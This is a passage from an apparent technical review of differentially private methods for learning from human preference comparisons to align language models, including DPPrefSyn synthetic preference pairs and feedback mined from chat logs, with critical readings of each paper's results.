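The second term pushes the model further towards the recorded choice to compensate for the flips. Averaged over the random flips, the terms for the wrong choice cancel and leave 1 − 2γ times the ordinary loss on the user's real choice, so on average both losses have their minimum at the same weights. A more obvious correction is to maximize the probability of the recorded choices, allowing for the flips, but the error bound for that method holds only when ε is above a threshold that grows with the possible size of the rewards.

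With the new loss, the error in the learned rewards is at most proportional to

(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) × √(d/n),

where n is the number of comparisons. Privacy multiplies the error by the same factor as in the simple case of one share. Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that no method that randomizes labels before collecting them can do much better, as long as the possible rewards are not very large.

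The company can do much better if users trust it with their real labels, because it can then add noise once, during training, instead of to every label. This is called the central model of DP, while randomizing each label before the company sees it is called the local model. The extra error from privacy shrinks in proportion to 1/(εn) in the central model, compared with roughly 1/(ε√n) in the local model when ε is small.

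Suppose 1,000 users each compare the same two answers and are evenly split. Without privacy, the measured share preferring each answer is typically off by 1.6 percentage points. Randomized response at ε = 1 raises this error to 3.4 points. If the company instead counts the real choices and adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to the total, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.14 points, and the overall error is still about 1.6 points.

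Chowdhury and colleagues also found smaller errors in the central model than in the local one when they simulated 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons with ε between 0.1 and 1. But they used δ = 0.001 for the central model, which makes its privacy guarantee too weak because δ should be smaller than one divided by the number of comparisons.

Both versions protect only the labels, on the grounds that the prompts usually come from public datasets. This makes sense when paid annotators compare answers to public prompts, but in a company's own log, the query may be more sensitive than the choice of answer.

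### Protecting the whole record

Research on private alignment by reinforcement learning began with Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They protect whole records by using DP in all three stages of training:

1. Fine-tune a language model on good answers with DP-SGD.
2. Train a reward model on human comparisons with DP-SGD.
3. Train the language model to score well with a private version of PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yu and colleagues also used.

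Each of the three stages uses a separate dataset. If no user contributes to more than one dataset, the privacy losses are not summed, and the whole process has the same ε as each stage. The reward model must be trained privately even though the last stage is also private. Otherwise, every PPO step would use information from all the comparisons, and the privacy accounting for DP-SGD is valid only if each step uses only the records in its own batch.

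In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews positively. Its average reward was −0.24 before training, 0.71 at ε = 1, 3.20 at ε = 4 and 3.32 without privacy (ε = ∞). Privacy therefore reduced the reward only slightly at ε = 4 but greatly at ε = 1. A ready-made sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so these figures show how privacy affects reinforcement learning, but not how it affects learning from people's choices.

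*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) avoids a private reinforcement-learning stage by using the whole privacy budget on the reward model, which can then learn from all the comparisons. Everything after that is post-processing, which uses no more of the budget. For each query, a public language model writes N candidate answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

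Reward models of this kind also suit DP-SGD better than DPO does. For a linear reward, the gradient from one comparison is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. If every feature vector has norm at most L, every gradient has norm at most 2L, so the developer can set the clipping threshold to 2L and no gradient will be clipped. DPO's gradients depend on the log-probabilities of the answers and have no such limit. Clipping them discards information and can bias the training.

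### When privacy becomes the main source of error

Cho and Sun bound how far their method falls short of the best possible policy, meaning the best rule for choosing answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²),

where η controls how far the policy may move from the original language model. As in the earlier bound for ranking from comparisons, the second term is the cost of privacy. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the first term but quarters the second.

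The terms are equal when n = 1/ε², and privacy is the larger source of error when n is smaller. This threshold is one comparison at ε = 1, 100 at ε = 0.1, and 10,000 at ε = 0.01. The value at ε = 1 shows that the threshold is not a recommended sample size. The formula is more useful for showing that the threshold rises a hundredfold when ε is made ten times smaller.

They also prove that every method with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, fall short by at least about

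max{ d/n, min[ 1/(nε), d/(n²ε²) ] }.

The proof uses two situations that differ only in which answer is better for one rare kind of query. The few records that reveal the difference can't strongly affect a private method's output, so the two situations are hard to tell apart from that output.

When n is above d/ε, the upper and lower bounds match, so no other private method can improve on this one by more than constant and logarithmic factors. With fewer comparisons, the bounds differ, and a better method may exist.

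The missing constants matter in practice. The theorem requires n to be at least (32L²/λ)·log(d/ρ), where ρ is the chance that the bound fails and λ measures how much the pairs of answers differ along the feature direction in which they differ least. With d features, λ can be at most 4L²/d, so the requirement is at least 8d·log(d/ρ). A model the size of Gemma-2B, which Cho and Sun use in their experiments, has about 2,000 features. With ρ = 5%, the theorem would require about 170,000 comparisons, but their experiment trained on 32,000. The theory also treats λ as a constant, although λ must shrink as features are added, so the true threshold may rise with d.

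### Results on human comparisons

Cho and Sun tested their method on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset of human comparisons. They froze Gemma-2B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, and trained only a linear reward on top of it. They measured how often each method favored the answer people had chosen in 8,000 held-out comparisons, where choosing at random would give 50%.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
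|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private reward model, then private policy training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

The advantage of about six to eight points is hard to interpret, because the first row shows how often the reward model gave the chosen answer a higher score, while the other rows show how often the trained chatbot gave it a higher total probability. Total probability tends to be lower for longer answers, however good they are.

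Raising ε from 0.5 to 2 improved accuracy by only 0.8 points, about as much as results varied between runs. According to the bound, this change makes the privacy term 16 times smaller, so accuracy should have risen sharply if privacy noise had caused much of the error at ε = 0.5. Cho and Sun suggest that the frozen model limits accuracy, since less noise cannot improve its features. The comparison has no result for ε = ∞, so it doesn't directly measure the loss from noise.

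Even a good private reward model can only choose among the answers it receives. In one example, a user asked for an executive's phone number. The model selected an answer with an invented number when it had two or four candidates, but selected a refusal when it had eight or more, which matched the human preference label.

In Cho and Sun's simulations with seven features, 1,000 comparisons and ε = 1, their method's advantage over private DPO depended on how far the policy could move from the original model. They report each method's shortfall as a share of the largest possible improvement, so a value above 1 means training left the policy worse than the original model. At η = 0.5, the most cautious setting, the shortfall was 0.43 for their method, 1.06 for private policy training and 4.80 for private DPO. At η = 1, their method and private DPO did about equally well. At η = 2 with only 100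 comparisons, private DPO did better.

### Letting the model replace noisy labels

With stronger privacy, randomized response makes individual labels almost worthless. Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PROPS*, try to repair them with a partly trained model. Like randomized response, their method protects only the labels. In its two-stage version, it works as follows:

1. Flip all the labels by randomized response and split the comparisons into two halves.
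2. Train a first model on one half with DPO.
3. Ask this model which answer is better in each comparison in the other half.
4. Combine its choices with the flipped labels, giving more weight to the more reliable source, and continue training on the result.

The method has to estimate how often the first model is wrong without looking at the real labels. If the model disagrees with a share μ of the flipped labels, and its errors are independent of the flips, its error rate is

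(μ − γ)/(1 − 2γ).

For example, if it disagrees with 38% of the flipped labels at ε = 1, its error rate is about 24%.

When two yes-or-no sources disagree, however, the method always uses the more reliable one. In this example, the model's error rate of 24% is lower than the labels' flip rate of 26.9%, so the method uses the model's choice for every comparison in the second half. The labels from users in that half then affect only the estimate of the model's error rate. At ε = 0.1, the model would replace all of these labels if it were right more than 52.5% of the time. This is a mild form of replacing users' judgments with a model's, since the model learned from other users' noisy choices.

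GPT-4 compared the resulting chatbots with ones trained on the flipped labels alone. The table shows how often it rated the PROPS chatbot better or called a tie, on prompts from AlpacaEval and the Truthy-DPO dataset.

| ε | AlpacaEval, Pythia-1B | AlpacaEval, GPT-2 Large | AlpacaEval, GPT-2 Medium | Truthy-DPO, Pythia-1B | Truthy-DPO, GPT-2 Large | Truthy-DPO, GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
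| 0.1 | 52.2% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 66.4% | 61.6% | 72.2% |
| 0.5 | 64.8% | 75.6% | 86.2% | 56.0% | 71.2% | 60.8% |
| 1 | 59.4% | 70.8% | 84.4% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 46.4% |

Counting ties as successes inflates the method's scores. If 10% of comparisons are ties, two equally good chatbots will each score 55%. Still, 14 of the 18 results are above 55%, so the method usually helped. The gains were not consistently largest at ε = 0.1, where the labels are noisiest and a model's judgment should be most valuable. The weak result on AlpacaEval may mean that the first model learned too little from such noisy labels to be useful.

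On HH-RLHF, a chatbot trained with PROPS won or tied 55% to 66% of comparisons with one trained by DP-SGD at the same ε. But DP-SGD protected the prompts and answers as well as the labels, which is harder. Teku and colleagues present these results as evidence for protecting only what is sensitive. That argument is good when the prompts are public, but not when they come from users.

### Changing the optimizer

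Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, protect whole records but replace DP-SGD with DP-AdamW. It adds noise to clipped gradients in much the same way, then adapts the size of each parameter's step using averages of past gradients. They trained several language models with DPO and PPO and scored the answers to 300 test prompts with a ready-made reward model. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and DPO, the average scores were:

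| Optimizer | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-AdamW | 1.598 | 1.493 | 1.881 | 1.873 |
| DP-SGD | 1.525 | 1.498 | 1.686 | 1.647 |

There are several reasons to doubt that privacy at ε = 3 does not reduce performance, as these scores suggest. The model trained at ε = 0, which can't learn anything from the data, scored higher than the one trained at ε = 1. The text and the results table give different scores for the same run. The paper adds up the privacy loss over three passes through the data in one place and claims a tighter accounting method in another, but it also says that this method does not directly apply to how it chooses batches. The published version also has placeholder text where the author contributions should be.

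DP-AdamW's advantage also has little to do with privacy. It beat DP-SGD by 0.20 at ε = 3 and by 0.23 at ε = ∞, so it may simply be a better optimizer for these models. Chen and colleagues recommend ε between 2 and 5, but developers would need better evidence before relying on that range.

### Protecting everything a user contributed

People who often use a chatbot may compare answers many times. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) show that randomized response works poorly in this case, because protecting all m labels from one user with a total privacy budget of ε leaves only ε/m for each label.

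Suppose each user makes 30 comparisons and the total privacy budget is ε = 1. Each label then gets ε = 0.033 and flips 49.2% of the time. By the earlier formula, a company would need 3,600 times as many comparisons as without privacy, so the 30 labels together are worth 1/120 of one unprotected label. If the company instead kept one label from each user and used the whole budget on it, that label would be worth 1/4.7 of an unprotected one, or about 26 times as much as the 30 labels together.

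Zhang and colleagues propose AUP-RLHF, which uses the extra labels. It averages the gradients from all of one user's comparisons, removes users whose averages are far from the rest, and adds noise to the overall average. An average over 30 comparisons varies less than a single gradient, so the users' averages lie closer together. Each user can then change the result less, so the method needs less noise. But removing outliers could exclude people whose preferences really are unusual.

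With n users who each contribute m comparisons, the error of randomized response is proportional to d√m/(ε√n), so it gets worse as each user contributes more. The bound for AUP-RLHF is proportional to d√d/(εn√m), which improves with more comparisons. This bound seems to leave out the ordinary error from limited data, because with more than about d/ε² users it would fall below the paper's own lower bound for any private method, which is impossible. Zhang and colleagues report that AUP-RLHF beat other user-level methods at writing text with a chosen sentiment and at summarization.

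The table shows the privacy guarantee that a stated ε = 1 gives someone who made 30 comparisons under each of these methods. Privacy losses are added up as in the earlier example of thirty chats.

| Method | Unit of privacy | Protects queries and answers | Total ε for 30 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | One label | No | 30 |
| PROPS | One label | No | 30 |
| Three-stage private training (2023) | One record | Yes | 30 |
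| Private reward model only (2026) | One record | Yes | 30 |
| DP-AdamW | One record | Yes | 30 |
| AUP-RLHF | All of one user's labels | No | 1 |

More careful accounting can reduce the totals of 30, but not to anywhere close to 1. A company training on its own users' chats would usually want to protect both their queries and everything they contributed, and none of these six methods does both. The accuracy of about 59% on HH-RLHF is therefore a benchmark only for synthetic data that protects one record at a time.

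## Synthetic preference pairs from a private reward model

A private reward model can also turn a log of comparisons into a dataset that a company can share. Gao and Yang's DPPrefSyn method trains reward models on users' real comparisons under DP, then uses these models to choose between new answers to public prompts. Developers can use the resulting preference pairs for DPO or reinforcement learning without further privacy loss.

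Gao and Yang believe this is the first method to generate DP synthetic preference data for aligning language models. Hou and colleagues had already built preference pairs from private data in 2025, but they ranked texts by how closely they resembled users' own writing. The claim therefore seems fair for pairs based on people's judgments of answers.

DPPrefSyn takes its queries and answers from public sources and learns only P(feedback | query, answers). Yu and colleagues did almost the reverse for their synthetic instructions, learning P(query) from the log and taking the answers and judgments from elsewhere.

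### From private comparisons to synthetic pairs

Each private record is a preference pair, and the method has six steps:

1. Compute an embedding of the prompt joined to the preferred answer and another of the prompt joined to the rejected answer, then subtract the second from the first.
2. Reduce each difference from about 1,000 numbers to 20, using a private version of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data varies most.
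3. Sort the differences into five groups with a private clustering algorithm.
4. Train a linear reward model on each group with DP-SGD.
5. For each public prompt, have a public language model write five answers. Pick one of the five groups at random, in proportion to its size, and score the answers with that group's reward model.
6. Record the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, or discard the prompt if their scores differ by less than 0.5.

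Subtracting one answer's features from the other's works because a linear reward model under the Bradley–Terry assumption uses only the difference between them. Gao and Yang expect people with similar tastes to produce differences that point in similar directions, so they cluster the differences. Because they group comparisons rather than people, one person's comparisons can end up in several groups.

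The PCA step can lose part of the preference signal before it reaches any reward model. If a user had chosen the other answer, the embedding difference would have the opposite sign but lie along the same line. The 20 directions therefore capture the ways answers differ most and depend very little on which answers people preferred. If users care about something that barely changes the embedding, such as one wrong number in a long reply, this step may remove it even at ε = ∞.

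PCA and clustering each use an eighth of the privacy budget, and the reward models use the rest. Training five reward models uses no more of the budget than training one, because each comparison belongs to only one group. The guarantee protects only one comparison at a time, including its prompt, both answers and the choice between them. Gao and Yang set δ to one divided by the number of comparisons, which is too large by the usual standard.

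The privacy proof also seems to omit a step. The method picks groups in proportion to their sizes, and the text describes these proportions as a DP histogram. But the printed algorithm computes them from the exact sizes, and the proof covers only PCA, clustering and reward training. If the software does the same, the stated guarantee does not quite hold. Private clustering algorithms often compute noisy group sizes, so the software may use those instead. If not, adding Laplace noise of scale 10 to each group size would fix the problem and add only 0.1 to ε. The noise would be small compared with the group sizes, which average about 2,800 comparisons even in the smallest dataset.

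### When preferences carry over to public prompts

Using public prompts saves much of the privacy budget. A private text generator has to learn how users write, which takes a model with millions or billions of parameters. DPPrefSyn learns five lists of 20 weights, plus the PCA directions and the group centers. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, it fits each list to an average of 32,000 comparisons, so the privacy noise should do little harm.

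The saving depends on the assumption that preferences learned from private prompts also apply to public ones. Gao and Yang argue that a person may ask a chatbot about many subjects while their underlying preferences stay the same. This is plausible for politeness, but less so for length or technical detail, because the same person may want different amounts of each for different questions.

In the two-worlds example, the method can produce the same synthetic data for both worlds, even without privacy noise. In world A, most medical users prefer full answers and most coders prefer terse ones, and in world B it is the other way round. Suppose that the embedding difference between a full and a terse answer points in the same direction for both subjects. In either world, 500 comparisons then point towards full answers and 500 towards terse ones. The method therefore finds the same two groups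 in both worlds and picks between them at random for every public prompt, whatever its subject. As a result, half of the medical pairs and half of the coding pairs favor full answers, and the rest favor terse ones.

Now suppose the medical and coding differences are perpendicular. World A has four groups: 400 medical comparisons favoring full answers, 100 medical comparisons favoring terse ones, 100 coding comparisons favoring full answers, and 400 coding comparisons favoring terse ones. When the method picks a coding group for a medical prompt, the full and terse answers get the same score and the prompt is discarded. When it picks a medical group, it favors full answers four times out of five, which is correct as long as it hasn't dropped the smaller groups.

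The embedding model therefore determines whether the link between query and preference survives, and real embeddings probably fall between these extremes. Picking the group to suit the prompt would help, but the method would first have to learn from the private data which subjects go with which groups, and this would use more of the privacy budget.

The candidate answers must also differ in the ways users care about. If the public model always writes long replies, no synthetic pair can record a preference for short ones.

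A company with unusual queries may struggle to find suitable public prompts. It could instead use differentially private synthetic instructions like those of Yu and colleagues, which would use some of the privacy budget but match its users' topics better. Gao and Yang did not test this combination.

### Results on three datasets

The experiments used three sets of human comparisons as private data: 14,167 from OpenAssistant's conversations, 160,800 from HH-RLHF, and 92,858 from TL;DR, OpenAI's dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. For OpenAssistant, the public prompts came from a set of machine-written instructions; for HH-RLHF, they came from a safety dataset; and for TL;DR, they came from BBC news articles. Meta's chatbot LLaMA-7B-chat generated the candidate answers.

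Gao and Yang then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they also trained Pythia-2.8B in the same two stages on the real data with DP-SGD, using half of the comparisons for each stage. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the human-preferred answer in the test data.

| Dataset and training | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = ∞ |
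|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, real data, SFT | 3.96% | 4.38% | 4.49% | 4.75% |
| OpenAssistant, real data, SFT and DPO | 5.65% | 6.18% | 6.32% | 8.20% |
| OpenAssistant, synthetic, SFT | 8.96% | 9.10% | 9.63% | 9.80% |
| OpenAssistant, synthetic, SFT and DPO | 9.86% | 11.04% | 12.05% | 12.36% |
| HH-RLHF, real data, SFT | 29.77% | 31.53% | 31.37% | 31.98% |
| HH-RLHF, real data, SFT and DPO | 35.00% | 37.02% | 36.94% | 38.72% |
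| HH-RLHF, synthetic, SFT | 54.90% | 55.21% | 55.63% | 55.95% |
| HH-RLHF, synthetic, SFT and DPO | 55.08% | 56.48% | 56.86% | 57.53% |
| TL;DR, real data, SFT | 21.19% | 22.57% | 23.04% | 23.82% |
| TL;DR, real data, SFT and DPO | 59.69% | 62.02% | 63.06% | 64.52% |
| TL;DR, synthetic, SFT | 61.92% | 62.49% | 62.29% | 62.55% |
| TL;DR, synthetic, SFT and DPO | 67.50% | 68.54% | 71.01% | 72.20% |

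Without any training, the model scored 2.11% on OpenAssistant, 12.14% on HH-RLHF and 11.64% on TL;DR. On HH-RLHF at ε = 2, training on the synthetic data raised the score to 56.48%, compared with 37.02% for private training on the real data. On all three datasets, training on synthetic data at ε = 0.5 scored higher than training on real data with no privacy protection.

That last result is a reason for caution, because something other than users' preferences must be improving the scores.

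### Where the improvement comes from

On HH-RLHF at ε = 2, the synthetic data's lead shrank from 23.7 points after SFT to 19.5 points after DPO, the stage that uses the comparisons. On TL;DR, it shrank from 39.9 points to 6.5. The table shows how many percentage points DPO added to the win rate in each case.

| Dataset | Real data, ε = 2 | Synthetic, ε = 0.5 | Synthetic, ε = 2 | Synthetic, ε = ∞ |
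|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 5.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| TL;DR | 39.5 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 9.7 |

Gao and Yang say synthetic pairs bring smaller gains because the model is already good after SFT and has less room to improve, which is probably part of the reason. They attribute the strong SFT results mainly to the quality of LLaMA-7B-chat's answers. The private reward models also contribute to SFT by choosing which of the five answers to imitate, but removing the privacy noise raised the SFT scores by only about a point or less.

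The private comparisons did have some effect. Raising ε from 0.5 to ∞ changes only how accurately the method learns from the private data, and it increased the final win rate by 2.5 points on OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF and by 4.7 on TL;DR. Each result averages five runs, and the increases are too large to be chance variation between runs. The increases probably understate the private data's contribution, because some signal remains even at ε = 0.5. Still, the increase on HH-RLHF is only about an eighth of the 20-point lead at ε = 0.5.

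The results in the table fit two possible explanations for the small effect of ε. The reward models may have so few weights that even strong noise leaves them accurate, which would be a success for the method. Or the win rate may depend so little on the reward models that making them less accurate barely changes it.

Changing the language model that writes the answers has a much larger effect. The next table shows win rates after DPO on OpenAssistant for three newer models.

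| Model trained | Real data, ε = 4 | Real data, ε = ∞ | Synthetic, answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ε = 4 | Synthetic, answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 54.92% | 59.41% | 51.69% | 86.52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30.06% | 33.85% | 36.01% | 36.24% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.79% | 59.13% | 42.28% | 60.25% |

Synthetic data did worse than private training on real data for two of the three models when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers, but better for all three when Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote them. The private comparisons were the same throughout, but the choice of generator changed Qwen-3-4B's win rate by 35 points. Removing the privacy noise changed each synthetic result by less than two points.

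### The controls and the one that is missing

Gao and Yang ran two controls on OpenAssistant at ε = 4 to show that better prompts and answers do not explain all of DPPrefSyn's advantage. In the first, DPPrefSyn used the private dataset's own prompts and scored 10.39%, compared with 6.12% for the baseline of private training on the real data. In the second, the same LLaMA-7B-chat generated new answers for the baseline, and a trained reward model ranked them into pairs before private training. This raised the baseline to 9.52%, compared with 11.85% for DPPrefSyn with its usual public prompts.

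The second control shows that the generator accounts for 3.4 of the 5.7 points between the original baseline and DPPrefSyn. The other 2.3 points may reflect users' preferences, but they may also reflect two other differences: DPPrefSyn had 52,000 prompts to the baseline's roughly 14,000, and only the baseline had to train the chatbot with privacy noise. In another experiment, DPPrefSyn scored 9.55% with 10,000 public prompts, almost the same as the improved baseline.

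The two controls, DPPrefSyn with the OpenAssistant prompts and the improved baseline, used the same prompts and generator and scored 10.39% and 9.52%, respectively. The difference of 0.87 points is about six of the 712 test questions, and repeated runs of DPPrefSyn typically varied by about a point. There is therefore little evidence that DPPrefSyn has an advantage when the prompts and generator are the same, and the remaining difference could come from training the chatbot without noise.

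None of the experiments replaces the private reward models with an uninformative or public alternative. One control would be to shuffle the users' choices at random before training. Another would be to rank the same five answers with a ready-made reward model, like the one in Yu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment. If either did as well as DPPrefSyn, the win rates would not be evidence that the synthetic data preserved the private preferences.

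Random labels would be an especially useful test because of how the method forms its groups. If every user chose by tossing a coin, the embedding differences would reflect no preferences, but the clustering would still group those that happened to point in similar directions. Each reward model would then learn to favor its group's direction and would seem to fit its data well, so a good fit within the groups is not evidence of real preferences.

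The remaining experiments vary the method's settings but keep its private reward models. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, using three or eight candidate answers instead of five lowered the final win rate from 11.85% to 10.93% and 11.29%, respectively. Using a different embedding model raised it to 13.03%, while removing the privacy noise raised it to only 12.36%. Using one group instead of five also lowered the win rate, which is some evidence that the grouping helps.

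In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used real data to demonstrate a practical control for the effect of preferences. They first trained a model equally on the preferred and rejected answers, so that it learned the dataset's style but not which answers people preferred. They then trained it further with a private version of DPO. On HH-RLHF at ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 judged the final model's answers better than the first-stage model's in 61% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the language model. Both stages used the same texts, so preference training is the likely cause of the improvement.

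### What the reward models learned

A more direct test is whether a reward model can predict people's choices. Gao and Yang report that their linear reward correctly predicted which answer people preferred in 66% of HH-RLHF comparisons, compared with 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. They do not state whether they trained the linear reward under DP for this test or how they combined the five groups' scores.

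The 66% figure looks more like a result without privacy. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on HH-RLHF with ordinary DPO reached 62.5% to 66.2%, while the private linear reward on Gemma-2B's features described earlier reached only about 59% at ε = 1. DPPrefSyn might do better because it has far fewer weights to learn. But without a value of ε, the 66% does not measure how well preferences are preserved under privacy protection.

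The printed examples suggest that the reward models learned something from the data. The preferred answer is longer than the rejected one in all five OpenAssistant examples, while the preferred summary is shorter in all five TL;DR examples. A general bias toward long or short text would not produce both patterns, but ten examples that the researchers chose are weak evidence.

The same examples show the limits of judging answers by 20 numbers. In one, the preferred summary of a short news story about a storm adds a wind speed and an organization that the story never mentions, while the rejected summary stays close to the text. In another, the preferred explanation of why 4/16 equals 1/4 claims that the denominator, 16, equals 4. Such a reward model may capture length and tone fairly well but miss mistakes that matter a lot to users.

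Choosing the best and worst of five answers should make the labels more reliable. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap between the best and worst of five is about twice that between two random answers. But the method records every choice as certain. When the score gap is 0.5, the reward model estimates that about 38% of users in that group would prefer the lower-scoring answer. The synthetic pair looks the same as one on which everybody agrees, so a new reward model trained on these pairs would tend to exaggerate how strongly people prefer the winner.

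Drawing each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability would avoid this, since 38% of such pairs would then favor the lower-scoring answer. This is post-processing, so it would not weaken the privacy guarantee, but the noisier labels might lower the win rate.

Averaging rewards later can also erase differences between the groups. In a reinforcement-learning experiment with PPO, Gao and Yang averaged the scores from the five reward models. An average of linear rewards is also linear, so if one group favors full answers and another equally favors terse ones, their preferences cancel out. PPO raised the OpenAssistant win rate from 9.33% after SFT to 10.11%, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 11.85%.

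### What the judge and the privacy attack measure

GPT-4o's verdicts are a reasonable measure of general answer quality, and Gao and Yang cite earlier work in which leading models' judgments agreed well with people's. But GPT-4o picks the answer it finds more helpful, or the summary it thinks is better, rather than predicting which one the private users would have chosen. If the users preferred terse answers and GPT-4o preferred full ones, data that preserved the users' preferences would score worse than data that ignored them.

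Win rates can also rise when a model learns very little about people's choices. On HH-RLHF, Jiang and colleagues found that DPO with DP-SGD at ε = 16 correctly predicted 55% of people's choices, compared with 64% without privacy and 50% by chance. In the DPPrefSyn paper, DPO with DP-SGD on the same dataset added 5.2 points to the win rate at ε = 0.5, compared with 6.7 without privacy. The two experiments used different models and settings, so the results may not conflict. Another possible explanation is that private training taught Pythia-2.8B to write better answers in general but not much about what these people preferred.

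A better test of synthetic preference data would be to train a new reward model on the synthetic pairs and measure how often it agrees with held-out human choices. Gao and Yang already had the comparisons needed for this.

They also tested privacy directly with a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a particular comparison was in the training data. They measured the attack's success by the area under the curve (AUC), where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. At ε = 4, the AUC was 62% to 70% for models trained on the real data and about 51% for models trained on synthetic data.

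The synthetic data gave almost the same result, 50% to 51%, with no DP noise. The attack therefore shows that training only on new text defends well against this kind of attacker, but it provides no evidence about the effect of the noise. A model that had learned nothing from the private comparisons would also score 50%. The test used 1,000 held-out comparisons, but the paper lists only 712 test examples for this dataset and does not explain where the others came from.

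### Stronger baselines and later work

Gao and Yang tested DPPrefSyn mainly against ordinary DP-SGD, a fairly weak baseline. They did not test it against the DP-AdamW methods that Chen and colleagues had published a year earlier, or against a private reward model trained directly on the same comparisons. No one seems to have independently replicated their results yet.

Jiang and colleagues offer a better way to train directly on comparisons when only the choice needs protection. In DPO, the gradient from one comparison is a multiple of

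v = ∇log P(a | x) − ∇log P(b | x),

where a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one. If the user had chosen b instead, the gradient would lie along the same line and point the other way. DP-SGD adds noise in every direction, potentially billions of them, but hiding the choice requires noise only along this line. Their method, PrivDPO, does this by multiplying each comparison's loss by a random weight that averages one and is sometimes negative. A negative weight pushes the model away from the answer the user chose, which gives every choice some deniability.

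The table shows how often each trained model predicted people's choices on HH-RLHF. The private methods use ε = 1 for each label.

| Model | Randomized response | PrivDPO | DPO without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

PrivDPO came within 1.2 to 2.7 points of training without privacy. The randomized-response baseline did not use a loss that corrects for flipped labels, such as Chowdhury and colleagues', so a stronger baseline may be possible. Unlike DPPrefSyn, PrivDPO does not protect the prompts and answers, and it produces a trained chatbot instead of a reusable dataset.

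For some tasks, a developer can avoid using human preferences. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) trains models on confidential problems whose answers a program can check, and treats all the model's attempts at one problem as a single private record. On two mathematics benchmarks, it kept 85% to 90% of the improvement from non-private reinforcement learning. This method works when an answer is either right or wrong, but it doesn't measure whether users prefer a full explanation or a terse one.

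## Chat sessions in which the next message is the feedback

The comparisons in the last two cases came from people who had agreed to choose between answers. In an ordinary chat log, much of the feedback is what the user does next, such as rephrasing the request, correcting the answer, saying thanks, or not replying. This feedback is plentiful and costs nothing to collect. But it concerns the previous answer, so synthetic data can preserve it only if the messages stay in order.

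### Finding the feedback

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* distinguishes positive feedback from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, and asking for missing information. The researchers labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the 34 conversations they drew at random from WildChat, feedback appeared in 30 of the second user messages and in 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards. Most of this feedback was negative.

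*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found far less feedback. It used GPT-4o to check messages for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. GPT-4o found at least one sign in no more than 12.8% of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations. The two studies must be counting different things. If a user asks a chatbot to label the axis of a plot it has just drawn, the 2025 study counts this as feedback, although it could just as well be the next step in the task.

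Automatic detection is also unreliable. When GPT-4o-mini read whole conversations in the 2025 study, it found only 36% of the messages that people had labeled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were false alarms. GPT-4o did better in *WildFeedback*, with a Cohen's kappa against human annotators of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

### Turning reactions into training data

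A complaint identifies a bad answer but does not supply a good one. Shi and colleagues build a preference pair from it in four steps:

1. Take the conversation up to the disliked answer as the prompt.
2. Record the disliked answer as the rejected one.
3. Have GPT-4o summarize what the user wanted, based on the complaint.
4. Have GPT-4o write a new answer with this summary in its instructions, and record it as the preferred one.

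This produced 20,281 pairs. In each pair, the user disliked the rejected answer but never saw the preferred one. In a second version of the dataset, a smaller model wrote both answers, so the user saw neither.

A version of LLaMA 3 trained on these pairs beat one trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4, in 45.5% of 540 test cases and lost in 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge, again GPT-4o, also saw the summary of what the user wanted. But GPT-4o had also written such summaries for the training data, and it agreed with human annotators only 57% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. On public benchmarks the advantage was smaller and inconsistent.

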